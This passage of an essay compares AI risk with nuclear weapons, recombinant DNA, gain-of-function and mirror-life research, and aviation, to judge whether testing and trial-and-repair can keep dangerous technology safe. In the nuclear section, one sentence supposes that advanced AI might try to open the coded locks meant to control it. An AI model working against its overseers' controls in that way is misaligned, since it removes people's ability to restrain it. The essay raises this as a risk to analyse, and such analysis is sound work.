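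Christopher Yeaw, a State Department official, said in February 2026 that the United States would return to testing, though not to multi-megaton explosions in the atmosphere. He also accused China of a secret low-yield test in June 2020. *ZDA načrtujejo obnovitev jedrskih poskusov* (2026), a Slovenian version of a report by the news agency AFP, adds that a Washington research centre found no convincing evidence of that test. The head of the international test-ban organisation said his staff had detected nothing consistent with such a test. The United States has signed the treaty banning all nuclear tests, but the Senate refused to ratify it.

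In March, another State Department official told senators that the government had not decided what a testing programme would look like, according to Newsmax's *State Dept* (2026). He did not rule out underground explosions. On 30 September, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the weapons, set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada. The purpose was to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to NNSA (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the experiment mimicked a "decoupled" test, in which a country muffles the shock by exploding a weapon inside a large underground space. As of early October 2026, the United States says that it intends to resume nuclear testing but has announced no programme of explosions.

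### What no test could reach

Deterrence is the idea that a country will not attack if it expects a devastating reply. Whether it works depends on what a few leaders believe and do in a crisis, and no experiment can reproduce that. The main evidence for deterrence is that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

That record allows only a weak conclusion. If 81 years without a nuclear war count as 81 independent trials, the rule of 3/n puts the yearly risk below about 3.7 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. With a risk of 1 per cent a year, there would be a 44 per cent chance of going 81 years without a nuclear war. These figures are rough because rivalries and arsenals changed, so the years are not really independent or alike. The record is also biased because only survivors can compile it, as in the collider case, but this matters less here because many people would probably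 survive a nuclear war.

Armed forces can rehearse receiving a warning and passing on an order, but not while explosions destroy headquarters and cut communications and officers believe their families may already be dead. The nearest available evidence of how they would behave is their behaviour in false alarms.

The political scientist Scott Sagan collected such cases in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of American nuclear forces, and used them to compare two theories of accidents. Some researchers hold that organisations can run dangerous systems very reliably if they put safety first, train constantly and provide backups. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are complex and fast-moving, because faults combine in ways nobody foresees and spread before anyone can intervene.

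Several of Sagan's cases come from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. One night a guard in Minnesota shot at an intruder, probably a bear, that was climbing a fence, and set off sabotage alarms at other bases in the region. At one in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong alarm, which sent pilots running to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. A few days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was heading for Florida. Somebody had been running a test tape that simulated such an attack just as a satellite came into view. In 1979, a training program again produced a false picture of a Soviet attack, on the screens of the main American warning centre.

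Sagan concluded that the evidence favoured Perrow. Backups and tests had sometimes caused the danger, and officers who feared blame had played down failures that others could have learned from. Someone who trusts well-run organisations can answer that people caught every one of these errors before a weapon exploded. The cases do not establish how close any of them came to war, but they show that forces failed in ways their commanders had not planned for and learned less from those failures than they could have.

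The effects of a large nuclear war also cannot be tested. Reines (1947), in *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere*, was already estimating at Los Alamos how many bombs it would take to contaminate the air. Test explosions showed what blast and heat do to buildings and equipment, but no test burned a modern city. Postol, in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas*, considers one-megaton bombs, whose centres can reach about 100 million degrees. Such a bomb gives off enough light and heat to start fires across a wide area at once. Scientists have also calculated how much the smoke from many burning cities would cool the climate. The answer depends heavily on how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, which nobody can test at that scale.

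Bethe wrote in 1946 that even someone who doubted the calculations ruling out ignition of the atmosphere would agree that an atomic war was immeasurably more likely to bring catastrophe.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Governments managed the danger of nuclear war mostly by restricting how people could use the weapons. Klyman and Piliero describe permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of a weapon, and report that the United States shared the technology with the Soviet Union. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated how the two navies behaved near each other rather than which ships they could own, so it stayed relevant as the ships changed. After the Cuban missile crisis, Washington and Moscow also set up a direct line between their leaders. Some of these controls are easily lost, as happened when New START, the last treaty limiting American and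 Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

Premise 1 therefore overstates the role of testing. Tests and calculations made the bomb itself predictable, though the tests harmed people such as the islanders of Rongelap. To prevent nuclear war, societies relied on threats, locks, treaties and repairs after near misses. They probably also relied on luck, as Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary during the Cuban missile crisis, later said. AI would not be the first technology whose worst hazard nobody could test, but the record of nuclear weapons cannot show that living with such a hazard is safe.

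The controls on nuclear weapons may also be hard to apply to AI. Klyman and Piliero note that a power station can run without the enrichment or reprocessing that a bomb requires, so inspectors can check for those activities, whereas peaceful and harmful AI have no such separation. They suggest borrowing rules about conduct instead, such as requiring developers to give notice before they begin a large training run. The American method of certifying weapons would transfer badly, because it works best when the design hardly changes, and AI developers replace their models every few months. Even a coded lock relies on the locked device not trying to open it, which is a safe assumption for bombs but may not be for advanced AI.

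## Biological experiments, from contained tests to experiments not to run

Premise 1 also covers biological experiments, and it describes quite well how scientists handled recombinant DNA in the 1970s. It fits badly with research that makes dangerous viruses more transmissible, because there the test can create the hazard. It does not fit mirror bacteria at all, because nobody has made them and many scientists think nobody should.

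### Recombinant DNA

To make recombinant DNA, scientists join DNA from different organisms, usually so that a bacterium will copy it. In the early 1970s the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria, and planned to put SV40 genes into the bacterium *E. coli*. According to Time's *Shaping Life In the Lab*, this shocked some of his colleagues because SV40 caused tumours in mice and hamsters, though it seemed harmless in monkeys, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. If the altered bacteria escaped, they might carry tumour genes into people. Robert Pollack of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory led the criticism, according to Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma*, and Berg postponed the experiment.

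In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (July 1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until somebody had tried to evaluate the hazards. The first type gave bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry, and the second joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The request had no legal force, but scientists seem to have observed it.

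About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide how the work could resume. In the *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), the organisers recommended matching containment to the estimated risk. Minimal-risk work needed only good laboratory practice, while high-risk work needed airlocks and treated exhaust air. The organisers admitted that the first estimates would be largely intuitive and expected them to improve as knowledge grew. They also listed experiments that no laboratory should do yet, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

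The organisers wanted biological barriers as well as physical ones, so that a bacterium that left the laboratory would die. Roy Curtiss and his colleagues in Alabama built a strain of *E. coli* that bile would kill and that needed a chemical the human gut does not supply. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American biomedical research, required that no more than one cell in 100 million of such a strain be able to maintain the inserted DNA outside laboratory conditions. Such a low failure rate would be very hard to demonstrate for a machine, but a millilitre of bacterial culture holds about a billion cells. By the rule of 3/n, finding no survivors in a third of a millilitre is enough to show that a strain meets the standard.

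A weakened host makes an escape less likely, but it does not show what would happen if the bacteria reached an animal's gut. Malcolm Martin, Wallace Rowe and their colleagues at NIH tested that in the late 1970s. They chose polyoma, a virus that infects mice very easily and is not known to harm people. Working in a maximum-containment laboratory, they put its DNA into *E. coli* and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. They checked the animals' blood for antibodies, which would appear if the virus had begun to multiply.

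The bacteria infected none of the mice. Damage to the viral DNA during copying could have explained this, so the researchers also cut that DNA out of its carrier and injected it by itself. It infected mice, so the DNA still worked and the bacteria had failed to deliver it. In further experiments, they injected a carrier virus holding two copies of the polyoma DNA end to end. This caused some infections, though far less readily than polyoma itself does.

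Martin and Rowe chose a case where infection should have been easy to produce, so the failure to produce it was considerable evidence that the risk was low. Critics pointed out that the experiments covered only one virus, and that the infections from the double copies showed the risk was not zero. The experiments also left open what a bacterium carrying a gene for a toxin or hormone might do.

In another reassuring test, volunteers swallowed the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, and it died out in their guts within days. NIH substantially revised its rules in December 1978, as the polyoma results were becoming known, and then revised them about every three months. By the early 1980s most work with the standard laboratory strain needed only the lowest level of containment. James Watson, who had signed the letter of 1974, came to regard the alarm as a mistake. The delay looks unnecessary in hindsight,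 but in 1974 nobody had yet done the experiments that showed the risk was low.

Here the scientists reversed the usual order of trial and repair. They began with strict rules and relaxed them as evidence arrived, so a mistake in the first estimates would delay research rather than kill people. The method has lasted, and NIH (2026) did not publish a draft policy to replace the guidelines that grew out of Asilomar until August 2026. The draft would extend the guidelines to all biohazards and ease the rules for low-risk work.

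### When the experiment creates the hazard

H5N1 is a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. It hardly ever spreads between people, and before 2011 virologists disagreed about whether it could ever do so easily. That year, Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin reported that they had altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose flu resembles human flu.

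The polyoma researchers asked whether a hazard existed, and a negative result could answer that question. To show that H5N1 could spread between mammals, Fouchier and Kawaoka had to make a version that did. Failure would have left the question open, because a different change to the virus might have worked. By succeeding, they created and stored a virus that, as far as anyone knew, did not exist in nature, and they produced instructions that someone else might follow.

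The answer was still incomplete. None of the ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air died of it, and nobody could ethically test how it would spread among people or how many it would kill.

In December 2011 an American advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details. The next month, flu researchers paused this kind of work for about a year. The board changed its advice after reviewing revised versions of the papers, and both appeared in full in 2012.

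The debate then turned to the risk of accidents, which the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the physician Thomas Inglesby estimated in 2014. They used the record of American high-containment laboratories, which had reported four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infection with a transmissible flu virus would spread widely at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a chance of roughly 0.01 to 0.1 per cent that a laboratory would start a pandemic in any one year. Allowing for how many people such a pandemic might kill, they estimated an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for each year that one laboratory did the work.

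Fouchier replied that an average over many laboratories is a poor guide to the risk at his own, where staff were vaccinated and wore protective suits with their own air supply. He lowered the historical rate to account for each of these precautions and concluded that his laboratory would cause an infection that spread to others less than once in 33 billion years.

He had a good reason to reject the average, but his own figure is hard to believe. It assumes that the precautions fail independently, which Knight and Leveson's software experiments had already shown to be a risky assumption. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that his argument is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the true risk is Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower estimate of 0.01 per cent a year. The overall risk is then about one in a million a year, which is some 30,000 times his figure but still only a hundredth of their lower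 estimate. Experience cannot easily settle the question, because ruling out a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent would take about 30,000 laboratory-years without an accident.

Laboratory accidents have already infected people. The SARS virus escaped from laboratories in Singapore, Taipei and Beijing in 2003 and 2004, and the Beijing escape infected nine people, one of whom died. In 1977 a flu strain that had vanished two decades earlier returned and spread around the world. Its genes had hardly changed in the meantime, so many researchers suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

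There is no agreed estimate of the benefits. Supporters say the ferret studies showed that an H5N1 pandemic was possible and identified mutations that health officials could look for in samples from birds. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that a mutation's effect depends on the rest of the virus, that monitoring was too patchy to make much use of a list of mutations, and that safer experiments could provide most of the same knowledge. If they are right, the benefits do not justify even a small risk of a pandemic.

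### Funding rules from 2014 to 2026

American policy on this research has changed several times, though the dispute over the numbers has not been settled. In 2014, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, and another CDC laboratory sent out flu samples contaminated with H5N1. That October the government stopped funding new work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. In December 2017 it lifted the pause and began reviewing each risky project before funding it. It issued a broader review policy in 2024.

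President Trump's executive order of May 2025 suspended federal funding for what it called dangerous gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen a new or stronger harmful property. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, makes the ban lasting. It covers any experiment that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to a vaccine, if the consequences for society could be serious. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition of such work.

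Before an experiment that might lead to one of these outcomes can begin, an independent review body must make sure that it falls outside the ban. Work counts as potentially dangerous if experts would expect a listed outcome with "a non-trivial likelihood", but not if they think it possible and highly unlikely. Experts will sometimes be surprised, so the policy also includes something like trial and repair, in which a researcher whose project may now fall under the ban must stop at once and report it within 24 hours.

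As of early October 2026, the new system is not yet running. Agencies have until 18 October to set up the review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to laboratories. The 2025 suspension stays in force until both are in place. The ban covers only federally funded work, and according to the policy, stopping privately funded work would take new legislation.

Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as prohibiting experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. But Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a worry that limits on carefully regulated research will leave the country less prepared for the next outbreak. The same disagreement about benefits arose in 2012. The policy determines who may receive federal money but does not reduce the uncertainty about the size of the risk.

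### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules of life can exist in two mirror-image forms, like a left and a right hand. Nearly all natural proteins consist of left-handed building blocks, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. In a mirror bacterium, every such molecule would be reversed. Evolution cannot produce one because it would have to reverse all the molecules at once. But chemists can already make mirror versions of large proteins and long stretches of DNA.

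Mirror life once seemed safe. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* reports that the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis proposed it as a contained system that would not interact with the rest of nature, because its molecules would not fit those of existing life.

In December 2024, Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists argued in *Science* that mirror bacteria could be dangerous because their reversed molecules fit poorly with those of natural organisms. An immune system detects bacteria partly by binding to molecules on their surface, and it might miss reversed ones. The viruses and microbes that keep natural bacteria in check might be unable to attack or digest mirror bacteria. A bacterium can still kill a host whose molecules don't fit its own, by multiplying in the blood. They thought mirror bacteria might cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread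 through soil and water with little to stop them.

They concluded that nobody should create mirror bacteria without compelling evidence that the danger is not extraordinary. WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) quotes them as extending this to organisms "with engineered biocontainment measures". Asilomar had relied on such measures, but the strain that Curtiss weakened had natural relatives in every human gut, and people had always lived with them. People have no such experience with mirror bacteria, and anyone who obtained a weakened one would have most of what they needed to build a stronger version. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* quotes Adamala, who had worked towards mirror cells herself, as saying that she could list the steps needed to build one, none of which relies on a breakthrough that might never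 come.

Researchers can still test parts of the hazard safely, because the laws of chemistry are almost exactly the same in a mirror. A natural antibiotic would therefore act on a mirror bacterium just as a mirror antibiotic acts on a natural one. A chemist can make the mirror antibiotic and try it on ordinary *E. coli*, without creating anything that reproduces. The same method works for single immune proteins. Researchers can also use computer simulations. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* reports that simulated antibiotics bound less well to mirror targets, as the warning predicts.

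One of the main uncertainties is whether a mirror bacterium could find enough food. It could not digest most natural proteins and might be unable to use natural sugars, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness. Ordinary *E. coli* can live on glycerol, so by symmetry its mirror image could too. Further experiments with ordinary bacteria could test whether blood or soil contains enough of these nutrients to keep a mirror bacterium growing.

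This method cannot test the whole hazard. Using it to learn how a mirror bacterium would fare in a living mouse would require putting a natural bacterium into a mirror mouse, which nobody can build. The alternative is to make the mirror bacterium itself, which might then escape. A sealed laboratory could probably contain it for a time, but a good result in a few mice would be weak evidence of how it would behave in the world's forests and oceans.

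Some scientists have replied that the warning is one-sided. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* objects that discussion has concentrated on the dangers, and also considers possible benefits. A British roundtable chaired by the government's chief scientific adviser was more concerned about how much any ban would cover. Its participants discussed both risks and opportunities on the path from single components to self-replicating cells (UK Government, *Mirror life*, 2025). The accompanying UK Government (2025) summary warns that banning all of this research could end useful work on medicines and materials. Adamala and her colleagues could accept this objection to an overly broad ban, because their advice concerned organisms.

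The evidence for the warning is also limited. Michael Kay, a biochemist who helped write it, said in a statement quoted by IFLScience that there was not yet enough information to estimate the risk definitively, but that a mirror cell, once made, would be incredibly difficult to bring back under control. These claims are consistent, since someone can be very unsure whether a disaster would follow and still be confident that nobody could reverse it.

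Official bodies have mostly agreed with the warning. WHO considers catastrophic harm from mirror life plausible and finds that chemists could get most of the benefits by making mirror molecules directly. It expects mirror life to be at least a decade away. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, calls for a global forum to agree on red lines well before anyone can build such an organism. The American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms.

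There is still no agreement on where to draw the red lines. According to WHO, some scientists would stop at the mirror ribosome, the machine that would let a mirror cell build its own proteins. A mirror ribosome cannot reproduce and could help to make drugs. But if researchers stop only one step short of a mirror cell, a single group could take that last step. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* gives an estimate of 10 to 30 years and about half a billion dollars for the whole project, which many governments and some companies could afford.

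### What decided the method

Premise 1 is therefore true of recombinant DNA research and false of the other two kinds. Biologists relied on tests when they could make a harmless stand-in for the danger, such as polyoma in mice for tumour viruses in people. They could run enough trials, and any harm would have stayed inside the building.

A lack of safe tests did not by itself lead to a ban. Nobody could safely measure how a more transmissible H5N1 would spread among people, but the United States funded research on such viruses for years, paused it in 2014, reviewed it case by case and then prohibited it in 2025. The evidence changed less than the policy did. The pause came after laboratory accidents, and the prohibition came after a change of government and a pandemic whose origin is still disputed.

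Agreement came more easily on mirror bacteria because restraint requires little sacrifice. Nobody has made any, no company sells them, and ordinary chemistry can supply most of the benefits. Flu researchers, by contrast, had laboratories, grants and a plausible claim that stopping their work would also lead to deaths. Anyone who cites mirror bacteria as a precedent for forbidding some AI systems has to account for this difference, since AI companies already earn large sums from the technology they would have to restrain. The precedent is also recent. The scientists who advised against mirror bacteria have so far asked people not to build something that nobody can yet build, and restraint will be harder to maintain once somebody can.

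## How trial and repair works, and what it needs

Societies tested less than premise 1 implies, and much of their safety came from repairing things after they went wrong. Under premise 4, such repair is enough when people survive the failures, notice them and fix the fault in time. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the best-known case for learning this way, and commercial aviation is its most successful example.

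### Wildavsky's defence of error

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and released radioactive gas. Four days later, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*, Wildavsky (1979) defended his view that a society which refuses risks ends up less safe. He thought critics of nuclear power wanted to replace trial and error with a rule that allowed no trials "without guarantees against error". Nobody can give such a guarantee about anything new, so the rule would stop every new technology, and he wrote that the steam engine would never have passed it.

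Wildavsky argued that blocking trials leaves existing dangers in place. First models are rarely reliable, and engineers improve them by seeing what goes wrong. With fewer trials, engineers have fewer mistakes to learn from, so more faults remain uncorrected. People also keep using whatever the new technology would have replaced. He therefore asked whether nuclear power was less safe than the other energy sources that people could afford over the next decade. More expensive energy also harms people, because poor people need resources to improve their health. In the introduction to *Searching for Safety* (1988), Wildavsky described the "jogger's dilemma", in which a run slightly raises the chance of a heart attack while it lasts, but regular running lowers the chance for the rest of the week.

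Precautions can also cost far more than their benefits are worth. Works in Progress' *The bad science behind expensive nuclear* describes British regulators' four-and-a-half-year review of a reactor design with a flawless safety record. The regulators demanded bulky filters on the ventilation ducts and a new duct layout. According to the manufacturer, the changes would reduce radiation exposure in normal operation by 0.0001 millisieverts a year. People in Britain receive about 27,000 times as much from all sources. The regulators also wanted better ventilation in an accident, but the design already had a separate system for that.

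Wildavsky distinguished anticipation, which means preventing a predicted harm before it occurs, from resilience, the capacity to absorb a harm that nobody predicted, recover and learn from it. He thought that societies needed both but relied too much on anticipation, because the harms that might occur vastly outnumber those that do. Guarding against all of them uses up money and skill that people would need in an emergency. It also favours large organisations, which can afford the precautions and tend to respond in the same way, so one mistake affects everybody. He preferred to spread the risk over several kinds of energy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it were about to dominate the industry.

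In the letter he still recommended anticipation for the "most likely or most dangerous" harms, since leaving everything to resilience would overwhelm people's ability to respond. A year earlier, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) had written in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the world were so precarious that a small error could spread into a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky also accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he thought resilience was usually better.

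This exception appears to cover an irrecoverable failure of advanced AI. But Wildavsky also warned that anticipation depends on experience or theory, and that where experience is unsafe, only theory is left. Theory can suggest endless disasters, and he gave no method for identifying the real ones. He also objected to adding caution at the end of a risk assessment, because the assessor has already given worse outcomes more weight. He was fair to warn against counting the same fear twice, but his objection is weaker when the probability itself is doubtful, as it is when a safety argument may contain a mistake.

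### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying between two Hawaiian islands lost about 18 feet of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. The escaping air swept a flight attendant, Clarabelle Lansing, out of the aircraft. The pilots landed on Maui about 13 minutes later, and everyone else survived.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident. It is independent of the airlines and their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and it cannot fine anybody or issue rules. The missing roof had fallen into the Pacific and nobody found it, so the investigators examined the flight recorders and the joints that remained. They found small cracks spreading from many of the rivet holes. A passenger also remembered seeing a crack in the fuselage as she boarded.

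The aircraft had made almost 90,000 flights, most of them short. Each flight inflates the cabin and stretches its metal skin slightly, and repeated stretching eventually cracks the metal, as repeated bending breaks a paper clip. Boeing had both glued and riveted the overlapping sheets of skin. On this aircraft the glue had failed in places, damp salt air had corroded the metal, and the rivets were carrying loads that the glue should have shared.

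Before the 737 entered service, Boeing inflated a section of fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights it planned for the aircraft, without finding serious cracks. But that section was new and its glue was sound. Boeing's designers also expected any long crack to turn aside at a reinforcing strap and open a small flap, which would let the air out safely. On Flight 243, many small cracks joined up instead. Downer (2019), in *On Ignorance and Apocalypse*, calls this an *epistemic accident*, one that results from a false belief that experts had good reason to hold. The tests could not expose the error because they were based on the same belief as the design.

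The NTSB was less forgiving. It blamed Aloha's maintenance programme for missing the damage and criticised the FAA for not requiring more inspection. Boeing had known for years that its early glued joints were unreliable, and in 1987 it advised airlines to inspect them, but the FAA made inspection compulsory for only some of the joints. Both accounts can be partly right, because nobody had foreseen exactly how the roof would fail, but people knew enough about the weakness to have repaired it beforehand.

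After the accident the FAA issued airworthiness directives, which airlines must obey to keep flying an aircraft. It used them to require inspections of older 737s and then the replacement of a row of rivets in the suspect joints. The industry also began a wider programme on ageing aircraft. In 2010 the FAA told manufacturers to set a limit on how long each type of large airliner could fly, based on the evidence that its structure would remain sound.

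Thousands of such repairs have accompanied a very large fall in risk. Downer (2017), in *Book Review*, notes that airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, and that the same rate today would mean more than 7,000 a year. Arnold Barnett of MIT and Jan Reig Torra calculated that one in 350,000 passengers boarding a commercial flight died in an accident or attack in 1968–77, compared with one in 13.7 million in 2018–22. In 2024 airlines made about 40 million flights, seven of which ended in fatal accidents, according to their trade association. More passengers died the following year, when a mid-air collision in Washington killed 67 people and the crash of an Air India jet killed 260. Better engines, radar and pilot training also contributed to the long decline, so learning from accidents explains only part of it.

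### The aviation paradox

Accident rates imply that an airliner's critical systems fail less than once in a billion hours, as Downer explains in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*. No affordable test could establish that before the aircraft enters service. Downer named this puzzle the *aviation paradox* in 2017 and, in *Rational Accidents* (2024), developed it into a general argument about dangerous technologies.

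To build a system that fails once in 10,000 hours, engineers have to foresee the conditions that occur about that often. To make it ten times as reliable, they have to foresee conditions ten times as rare. Eventually, reliability depends on conditions that nobody thought to test. Downer argues that aircraft makers got past this limit by learning from aircraft in service. They investigated accidents and near misses in great detail, and they kept new airliners similar to old ones so that the lessons still applied. They often delayed or gave up commercially promising materials and technologies, a practice Downer calls *innovative restraint*.

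The amount of flying matters too. If an average flight lasts two hours, 40 million flights a year add up to 80 million hours. The world's roughly 400 power reactors run for a total of about 3.5 million hours a year. Throughout history, reactors have run for some 20,000 reactor-years, which is about as many hours as airlines fly in just over two years.

Concorde had neither advantage, because its supersonic design was radically new and airlines operated only 14 of them. Himal Southasian's *The Concorde and the nuclear reactor* reports that tyres burst during take-off on four occasions between 1979 and 1981. In July 2000 another burst tyre led to a fire and a crash that killed 113 people. Concorde had made fewer than 100,000 flights, so a single crash gave it a far worse record than ordinary jets. One accident is weak evidence of a crash rate, but it fits Downer's claim that airliners are safe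 because of long experience with a particular kind of aircraft.

*Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) applies the argument to the AP1000, a reactor designed by the American company Westinghouse. Older reactors need electric pumps to cool them in an emergency, and at Fukushima in Japan in 2011 a tsunami flooded the generators that should have powered the pumps. The AP1000 has a water tank above the steel vessel that contains the reactor. In an emergency, valves open and the water runs down over the hot steel. As the water evaporates, rising air draws cooler air in through openings in the surrounding building. This cooling can continue for about 72 hours without outside power.

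The design removes a known weakness, but engineers have decades of experience with pumps and very little with this arrangement. Westinghouse calculated that the core of an AP1000 would melt about once in 2.4 million years of operation. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would require 400 identical reactors to run for nearly 18,000 years without a meltdown. At least five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years of operation, or about one every 4,000 reactor-years. Most of that operation was in older designs, so the record can neither refute nor confirm Westinghouse's figure.

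Downer and Ramana go further and argue that we should expect reactors to be unreliable, because designers lack the same knowledge that assessors would need to establish how reliable a reactor is. This does not necessarily follow. An engineer can make a bridge strong enough to carry several times its heaviest expected load without knowing how often it will fail. The systems that control nuclear weapons are a similar case. Nancy Leveson (2020), a safety engineer at MIT, observes that they have produced a few false alarms in 50 years but no loss, and she gives most of the credit to very conservative engineering. Fifty years is a short record for a very rare event, though, and the near misses Sagan describes suggest that luck helped. Downer's argument is therefore stronger as a criticism of regulators who claim to know that a reactor is extremely safe than as a prediction that the reactor will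 fail.

Even manufacturers with long experience can be careless. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Downer reads the incident as a sign that Boeing had lost some of the habits that made its aircraft safe. He argues that regulators cannot fully write those habits into rules because people have to use judgment, for example in deciding whether a design change counts as minor.

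### Missiles and system safety

Engineers call aviation's cycle of flying, crashing and repairing *fly-fix-fly*. In the 1950s and early 1960s, the US Air Force found that this cycle worked badly for ballistic missiles. To deploy the missiles quickly, the service developed them at the same time as their launch sites and crew training. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that it used this method, called concurrency, on all its ballistic missiles. A mistake in one part of the programme could therefore affect the others before anyone had tested them together.

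Four of the 71 liquid-fuelled Atlas F missiles blew up in their underground silos during tests within eighteen months of entering service, according to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013). The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but it could not do so with unpiloted missiles. Investigators traced many of the early losses to design, operations and management, including problems at the interfaces between parts of the system.

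Fly-fix-fly was expensive here, since each failure could destroy a missile and its silo. The Air Force also could not wait for a nuclear war to find out what would go wrong in one. Its engineers therefore developed *system safety*, in which analysts look for hazards before a system operates. They list the outcomes that the system must never produce, work out how each could arise, and change the design or operating rules to prevent it. Then they check that those protections still work as the system changes. The Minuteman missile was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme.

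A dangerous outcome can occur without any part breaking. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander as it descended to Mars. The most likely explanation is that its legs jolted as they unfolded, the sensors in them registered the jolt, and the software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres up. The legs and sensors behaved as engineers would have expected. Testing each part for reliability could therefore have missed the danger, but an analyst who started from the rule that the engines must not stop before landing would have had a reason to ask what might stop them.

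*System safety engineering* (2014) bases Leveson's later method on safety rules. At the Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, the rule would have been never to let water touch methyl isocyanate, the chemical that escaped in 1984 and killed thousands of people. Leveson considers fly-fix-fly, or repairing a design after each accident, inadequate wherever one accident can do so much harm. System safety still depends on somebody thinking of the hazard, and analysts who share a false belief with the designers will miss the same hazards, so industries that use it continue to investigate accidents.

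### Six conditions

Aviation and the early missiles suggest a more detailed version of premise 4. Trial and repair works when six conditions hold, each of which has failed in at least one case: failures begin small, people notice them, investigators can trace the cause, engineers can repair it, the lesson applies to the next design, and repairs arrive faster than the stakes grow.

At Fukushima, the first failure was too large for trial and repair. The builders had planned for a tsunami of less than six metres, and the wave that arrived was about 14 metres high. Regulators had checked the defences against the designers' assumptions about earthquakes. The first wave to show that those assumptions were wrong also led three reactors to melt down. Downer treats this as partly an epistemic accident, meaning one caused by a reasonable assumption that turns out to be wrong. He acknowledges, though,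 that geologists had better evidence by 2011 and that the operator might have acted on it.

People can overlook a danger that builds up slowly. Alaska Airlines Flight 261 crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after the threads wore away in a mechanism that controls the tail. The manufacturer had first recommended greasing the mechanism about every 350 flight hours. Alaska gradually extended the interval to about 2,500 hours, and each extension seemed justified because nothing had gone wrong. Dekker, in *Why we need new accident models*, calls such cases a "drift into failure". Harms from a product can be just as hard to notice if they appear late and are spread across many people. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, this often keeps environmental regulators in "catch-up mode". Small failures also stay hidden when people fear punishment for reporting them. Braithwaite points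 out that aviation regulators tend to reward people who confess errors and to punish cover-ups.

The cause of a disaster can be hard to find even when the disaster itself is obvious. In 1991 a Boeing 737 rolled over and crashed near Colorado Springs, killing 25 people, and the NTSB could not explain it. In 1994 another 737 crashed in a similar way near Pittsburgh, killing 132. In 1999, after the crew of a third aircraft had survived a similar loss of control, investigators settled on the explanation that a valve could jam and push the rudder the opposite way from what the pilot wanted. Until then, airlines kept flying thousands of aircraft with the fault.

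Knowing what caused a mistake does not help if nobody can undo it. In 1935 Australian scientists released cane toads in Queensland to eat the beetles that were damaging sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles, but they poisoned native predators and spread across the north of the country. Australians know exactly how this happened, but they cannot remove the toads because the toads keep breeding.

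Some accidents yield few lessons that apply elsewhere. At Three Mile Island, a stuck valve, misleading instruments and operator mistakes coincided, and Downer argues that preventing a repeat of that coincidence would not prevent the next accident. He probably understates what the industry learned, since American plants improved their control rooms and operator training afterwards. Experts can also set a lesson aside. In *Disowning Fukushima*, Downer argues that public accounts of the disaster let risk assessors treat it as irrelevant to their methods. Unless they are right that each accident is peculiar to one plant or country, and its lessons therefore carry over poorly, the industry is ignoring lessons it could use.

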